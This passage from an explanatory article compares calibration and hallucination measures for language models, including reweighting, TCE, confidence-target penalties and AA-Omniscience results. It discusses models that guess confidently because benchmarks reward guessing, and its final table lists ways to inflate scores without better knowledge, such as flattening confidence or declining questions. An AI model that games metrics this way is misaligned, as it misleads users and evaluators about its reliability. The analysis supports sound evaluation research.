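|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Model A's average confidence equaled its accuracy, while model B's was 20 percentage points too high. Neither model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet reweighting moves B ahead of A.

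The last column assumes that A correctly answered every question that B answered correctly. Of 1,000 questions, both models get 400 right and 200 wrong, so accuracy on the shared outcomes is 67%. That is closer to B's 60% than to A's 80%, and the ranking reverses again.

The problem remains when confidence varies from answer to answer. Reweighting a model's answers to lower its accuracy from 80% to 40% divides the odds of being right by six at every confidence level. If the model was calibrated, its weighted accuracy falls to 76% on answers given with 95% confidence and to 14% on those given with 50% confidence. Every calibrated model looks overconfident after this adjustment, because the reweighting lowers its accuracy without changing its confidence.

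A real model might lower its confidence on questions it found that much harder. DeepSeek-R1 did so almost perfectly on LifeEval, where the difficulty was obvious. Reweighting uses only the confidence the model reported on the original questions, so it can't account for this.

Which model scores better can also depend on the accuracy at which the analyst compares them. The invented model has a better Brier score than an always-certain model when both are 70% accurate, but a worse one when both are 90% accurate (0.133 against 0.100). Yang and colleagues reweight the stronger model down to the weaker one's accuracy, but an analyst could just as well reweight the weaker model up to the stronger one's.

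For the two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, the result probably depends on that choice. If the small model's confidence on the shared outcomes is typical of its confidence on all its answers, its Brier score at 71.7% accuracy would be about 0.22, slightly worse than the large model's 0.205, and there would be no reversal.

Skill scores, which compare each model with a constant forecast of its own accuracy, rank the models in the same order as the raw scores here. The large model scored −0.01, so its stated confidence was about as good as a constant forecast of 71.7%. The small model scored −0.29, so its stated confidence was much worse than a constant forecast of 41.4%.

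### What Yang and colleagues claim for the methods

Yang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say reweighting is valid only if confidence among right answers and confidence among wrong answers would each stay comparable when accuracy shifts. Their main finding, as they put it, is that raw scores mix the quality of confidence with the number of right answers, not that larger or reasoning models are poorly calibrated.

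They also advise against relying on one method. They recommend reporting reweighted scores by default, using shared outcomes as a check, and treating shared candidates as a diagnostic. They consider a conclusion stable if reweighting and shared outcomes agree. In 79.2% of cases, these two methods agreed on whether the ranking reversed.

Agreement between the two methods shows that a result doesn't depend on which questions the analyst kept or how they were weighted, but it can't show that the model with the better adjusted score has confidence that better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example of models A and B, both methods reverse the ranking because both score A at an accuracy it didn't have. AUROC measures more directly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and reweighting those answers doesn't change it.

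A reversal does show, more narrowly, that the better raw score depended on the model's higher accuracy, and that the same confidence would have served users worse if the model had been wrong more often. This is useful to know for someone who plans to use the model on harder questions and has no reason to expect its confidence to adjust. Yang and colleagues leave for future work whether their adjusted rankings predict how well models do in practical uses, such as deciding which answers to withhold.

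### A calibration error based on statistical tests

*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) considers classifiers that predict rare events, such as fraud. A low ECE for such a classifier may mean only that the event is rare. If an event happens 1% of the time and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.01%, the prediction is a hundred times too low, but the gap is only 0.99 percentage points. A prediction of 49% for an event that happens half the time has a slightly larger gap, 1 percentage point, though most people would call it nearly perfect.

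Test-based calibration error (TCE) is the percentage of predictions that fail a statistical test, so it always lies between 0 and 100. ECE instead averages the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute TCE, the analyst groups the predictions by predicted probability, as for ECE, and then uses a binomial test to check whether each prediction is compatible with the outcomes in its group.

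In a simulation with 6,000 test cases, Matsubara and colleagues trained one classifier on data where the event happened half the time and another on data where it happened 1% of the time. They tested the first at the same rate and the second at double its rate:

| Rate in training and in testing | ECE | TCE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 1% and 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

ECE is nearly the same for a classifier that fits its data and one whose predictions are about half what they should be, but TCE differs clearly between them.

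A language model's answers can go into the same formula, with correctness as the event, but the result won't be independent of accuracy. Calculating TCE for the invented model, at the usual 5% significance level and with each confidence level as its own group, gives:

| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE with 100 questions | 24% | 60% | 100% |
| TCE with 1,000 questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

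With 100 questions, TCE rises as accuracy falls, because more of the model's answers are in a group with a detectable gap. With 1,000 questions, the test detects even the five-point gap among the "90%" answers on the easiest exam, so TCE reaches its maximum on every exam and is the same for a five-point gap as for a 72-point gap.

If a model always claims complete certainty, one wrong answer is enough to rule out its stated probability of 100%, so its TCE is 100% whether it gets 10% of its answers right or 99%. Because TCE also depends on the number of questions, two models' TCEs are comparable only on question sets of similar size. They are best read beside ECE, which measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Matsubara and colleagues tested TCE on classifiers with two outcomes, not on language models, and left open how it behaves as the amount of data grows.

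## Calibration measures beside accuracy and penalised scoring

Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC all require a confidence score for every answer. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, which requires only knowing whether each answer is correct. Some newer benchmarks also work without confidence scores, but they accept "I don't know" as a response and deduct points for wrong answers, so the questions a model answers indicate how confident it is.

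### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

Accuracy counts right answers and treats every other outcome alike. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Accuracy is slightly higher for o4-mini than for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini also gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it hardly ever declined to answer. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

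Abstention also changes what accuracy measures. In the earlier examples the model answered every question, so its accuracy was the share of questions on which its best answer was right. A model that abstains usually withholds some right answers too, so its accuracy falls below that share. GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy in this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it became more accurate than o4-mini once each question stated how answers would be scored.

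### Why guessing pays

The comparison illustrates an argument that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, first made in a preprint. They wanted to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently when researchers already have methods that reduce the problem. Their answer has four steps:

1. Most influential benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer.
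2. Under that marking, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
3. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores.
4. Development therefore favours models that guess when unsure, so confident errors persist.

The second step is that a guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* points, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining unless the guess is certain to be wrong. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

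Kalai and colleagues looked at ten well-known benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer containing falsehoods. The sample is small, but it includes several of the tests that developers quote most.

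The third step has the least direct evidence. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer would lose accuracy by adopting a simple remedy. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Errors fell for all four models, but accuracy inevitably fell too, because the remedy can only replace answers with abstentions.

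This experiment shows that accuracy penalises caution, but it does not show how strongly developers respond to the penalty. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers evidently sometimes accept a small loss of accuracy.

The gain from guessing also depends on the type of question. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. If each question has four options, guessing randomly on the other 400 raises its accuracy from 60% to about 70%. If those 400 questions ask for birthdays, random guesses will add about one correct answer. The incentive to guess should therefore be strongest on multiple-choice tests.

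Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They derive this for models whose output probabilities match the training text in a weak sense that they also call calibration. A model that never makes errors must be badly calibrated in this sense, but a model that abstains on every birthday it doesn't know can still be calibrated in the usual sense on the ones it gives.

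### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. A model with probability *q* of being right expects

*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

from answering. This is positive only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen target *t*, the tester sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

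*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 |

The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. The 2026 paper uses 3.

The last column describes a version without negative marks, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. Like the version with negative marks, it rewards answering only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Kalai and colleagues used it in their experiment because they found it simpler to understand.

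With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores −51. The older model, o4-mini, gives two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it ranks higher only if the penalty is below about 0.04 points. At a penalty of 1, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

Exams have long used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also recommend that testers state the target in each question, and that they do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model can be best at every penalty, because low penalties favour guessing and high penalties favour abstaining. If each question states the penalty, one model can adjust how readily it answers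 and score best at every penalty. The 2026 paper calls such questions "open rubric".

A single target tests confidence at only one threshold. At a target of 50%, a model that treats a 55% chance of being correct as 95% gets the same score, since it would answer either way. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest comparing accuracy and error rates across several targets to check what they call behavioral calibration.

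Averaging over targets leads back to the Brier score. Suppose a tester spreads the targets evenly between 0 and 1 and gives credit *t* for abstaining, and the model answers whenever its confidence *p* is above the target. Averaged over the targets, a question earns *p* + (1 − *p*²)/2 if the model's answer to it is right, and (1 − *p*²)/2 if it is wrong. For the whole set, this works out as

average score = ½(1 + *a* − Brier score).

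Here *a* is the model's accuracy when it answers everything. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is the combination that Damani and colleagues used as a training reward. So if a model follows its own stated confidence, testing it at many targets gives the same total as subtracting its Brier score from its accuracy. The tester also learns whether the model does follow its confidence when deciding what to answer.

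### Objections to scoring with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete. A date that is wrong by a day counts the same as one wrong by a century. A biography may contain twenty true claims and one false one. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant.

Professional documents need another scoring rule. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes a legal test in which work that meets every requirement still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. This rule discourages a model from adding doubtful details to good work, but it doesn't reward declining a task, because declining also scores zero.

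The choice of penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from an error depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym matters less than an invented weight limit for an elevator. They consider a penalty of 1 better than none but not right for every purpose. They argue that any stated penalty is at least fair to the model.

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model may abstain correctly when told that an error loses three points, but still guess when a user asks for a date without mentioning a penalty. Good results on open-rubric questions show that the model can control its guessing, but its behaviour without that instruction needs a separate test.

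### The Omniscience Index and the hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known current benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no search tools. The instructions say that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but don't specify a confidence target or the penalty.

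A grading model sorts the responses into *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a*′ abstentions. The headline score, now called the net score, is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*′).

The index applies a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the true figure is 24.8, scores zero, so a model that is unsure of the decimal can avoid the penalty by rounding.

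Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy, *c* divided by all questions, and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*′).

The denominator of the hallucination rate contains only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 80 wrong and abstains on 20, its hallucination rate is therefore 80%, although only 8% of its responses are false.

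Writing *A* for accuracy and *H* for the hallucination rate, the three figures fit together as

Omniscience Index = 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)],

so any two of them determine the third.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They consider this a minor limitation because no real model behaved that way. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

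### Abstaining on the three exams

Suppose the invented model that reports either 90% or 30% confidence now answers at 90% and abstains at 30%. This rule is sensible for a target of 50% if the model's reported confidence is treated as its probability of being correct.

| Per 1,000 questions | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 720 | 400 | 80 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 200 | 360 |
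| Abstentions | 240 | 400 | 560 |
| Net points, answering everything | 800 | 0 | −800 |
| Net points, abstaining at "30%" | 680 | 200 | −280 |
| Net points, best possible rule | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate, answering everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate, abstaining at "30%" | 14% | 33% | 39% |

The column headings give the accuracy *a* that the model would have if it answered every question. Its confidence behaviour and its rule for abstaining are the same in every column, but its net score ranges from 680 to −280. The score per 1,000 questions is 1,200*a* − 400, so each increase of ten percentage points in accuracy adds 120 to the score.

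The same rule helps on one exam and hurts on another because the model's confidence isn't calibrated. On the easiest exam, 75% of the answers it gives with "30%" confidence are right. Withholding them avoids 60 wrong answers but loses 180 right ones, for a net loss of 120 points. On the hardest exam, only 18% of its "90%" answers are right, so it should withhold those as well and score zero. Recalibrating the model separately for each exam would lead it to the best possible rule every time. Penalised scoring therefore rewards calibration only where poor calibration puts an answer on the wrong side of the target.

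The hallucination rate also depends on accuracy, but less obviously. On every exam, this model answers 40% of the questions it would get wrong. The published rate is lower because its denominator also includes questions the model would have got right but declined to answer. These make up 180 of the 280 questions in the denominator on the easiest exam, but only 20 of the 920 on the hardest. A tester could remove this effect by asking the questions again with no penalty for wrong answers, to see which ones the model would have answered correctly.

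A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns something. Suppose it gets 400 questions right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 300. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 300 of the 600 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 200 of the questions it abstained on, with no other change, it has 600 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 abstentions. Its rate rises to 75%, although its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) improves from 100 to 300.

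According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. On the easiest exam, the invented model would get 9.0 of these 15 points by answering everything and 11.5 by abstaining at "30%". Abstaining would therefore raise its overall index score, even though it lowers its net score by 120 points. If the model declined every question, it would get 5 points on any exam, more than the 3.8 it gets on the hardest one by abstaining only at "30%".

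### Results in 2026

Models have improved greatly on AA-Omniscience since its launch. The table shows selected results, with the missing figures calculated from the identity above. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the original version's.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
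|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a model with both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that, when the model came out in April, it had the highest accuracy the company had measured on the benchmark. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question, so when it didn't know the answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one.

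The newer model has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on version 1.1, but it too gives wrong answers to most of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon is about nine points less accurate but gives about a fifth as many wrong answers, so it ranks first on the net score. Fable 5.1 would rank ahead of it if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

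Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must be below about 49%. On the original questions, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from the tiny MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. A model can have a rate that low without knowing much, but it must abstain or give a partial answer on almost every question it can't answer correctly.

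The change of version also shows that the net score depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with others, and most models' scores fell. The company attributes the fall to the new question set, not to changes in the models. By the invented model's formula, if its accuracy fell from 50% to 40% because easy questions had been removed, its index would fall from 20 to 8.

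### The case for accuracy

Penalised scores also depend on the base rate, so they aren't a simpler, cleaner replacement for accuracy. Accuracy is easy to understand, and researchers can report it for every benchmark with an answer key. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it also combines two things users want, correct answers and a model that answers enough of the questions.

Accuracy doesn't depend on how someone words a request for confidence. A model can reduce its calibration error on a hard exam by lowering all its confidence figures, and it can reduce its hallucination rate by declining questions, but neither increases the number of right answers.

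Guessing raises accuracy only slightly on questions without answer options. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered nearly every question and was only two points more accurate than a model that declined half of them. Accuracy is therefore a fairly good measure of a model's knowledge on such questions, provided the model attempts all of them, but users can't use it to judge which answers to believe.

### The case for reporting calibration as well

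Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense base their case on that last point. Two models that are each right 90% of the time aren't interchangeable if one expresses low confidence in its errors and the other expresses equal confidence in all its answers. A person can check the first model's low-confidence answers, and a program that acts on its output can stop and ask for help. The second model's confidence doesn't show either of them which answers to doubt.

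They add that researchers rely on models' confidence without checking it. Some use one model to grade another's work or to write training data for the next model, and an overconfident model's errors end up in the grades or the data. They also argue that training improves what developers measure. After pretraining on text prediction, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training makes their calibration worse even as accuracy rises.

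Most existing benchmarks could report calibration with little extra work, because they already mark each answer and would only need to add a confidence figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score beside the main score, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method. They consider this compatible with the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to change the main score rather than add another. Calibration is harder to report for long free-form answers, because researchers haven't agreed on what confidence or correctness means for a whole essay.

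Reporting accuracy beside a calibration score also makes the calibration score easier to interpret. A reader who knows the accuracy *a* can compare the ECE with 1 − *a*, the ECE of an equally accurate model that is always certain, and the Brier score with *a*(1 − *a*), the score from always forecasting *a*.

It is less clear which calibration score to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, which is right for a user who takes a stated "90%" literally. But AUROC is more relevant than ECE for an operator who sends the least confident tenth of answers to a human reviewer.

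### What developers publish

Few developers report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including three documents from 2026, for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration score. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include one, and showed how later training had affected it. The review is illustrative, not exhaustive, and its authors say they may have missed isolated cases.

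At least one major developer has published error rates separately from abstention rates. OpenAI took its comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini from its 2025 GPT-5 system card, which reports both.

Independent testers sometimes collect confidence scores without reporting a calibration score. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the official instructions, which include a request for a confidence score with every answer. In describing the results, it mentions only the overall score and the scores on the reasoning and knowledge halves. Scale Labs, by contrast, lists calibration error beside accuracy on its leaderboard for the original exam.

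### The measures compared

The second column of this table gives the question each measure is used to answer. The last column lists ways to improve a score without knowing more about the subject or about which individual answers are right.

| Measure | What it tells the reader | Dependence on accuracy | How to improve it without better knowledge or self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model gives the right answer | Complete | Guess instead of abstaining, especially on multiple-choice questions |
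| ECE and RMS calibration error | How far confidence is from the share of right answers | Strong: more accuracy lowers the error of an overconfident model and raises that of an underconfident one | Give every answer the same confidence, close to the expected accuracy |
| Brier score | How close confidence is to the outcome, answer by answer | Strong: includes the term *a*(1 − *a*) | Move all confidence figures toward the expected accuracy, or deliberately give wrong answers with 0% confidence |
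| AUROC | How often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | None if confidence behaviour is fixed, but the estimate is noisy when right or wrong answers are few | Base confidence only on how hard the question looks, on a set that mixes easy and hard questions |
| MacroCE | How far apart average confidence is on right and wrong answers | None if confidence behaviour is fixed | Round confidence to 100% or 0% |
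| AURC and AUGRC | How many errors remain as the model withholds its least confident answers | Strong: with random confidence, AURC equals the error rate | Rank answers only by how hard the question looks |
| Net score (+1, 0, −1) | Whether right answers outnumber wrong ones | Strong | Decline everything on a very hard set, or give vague answers that count as partially correct |
| Hallucination rate | How often the model answers wrongly when it doesn't answer correctly | Moderate: withheld right answers lower it, and newly learned answers can raise it | Decline more questions, whether or not the model knows the answers |
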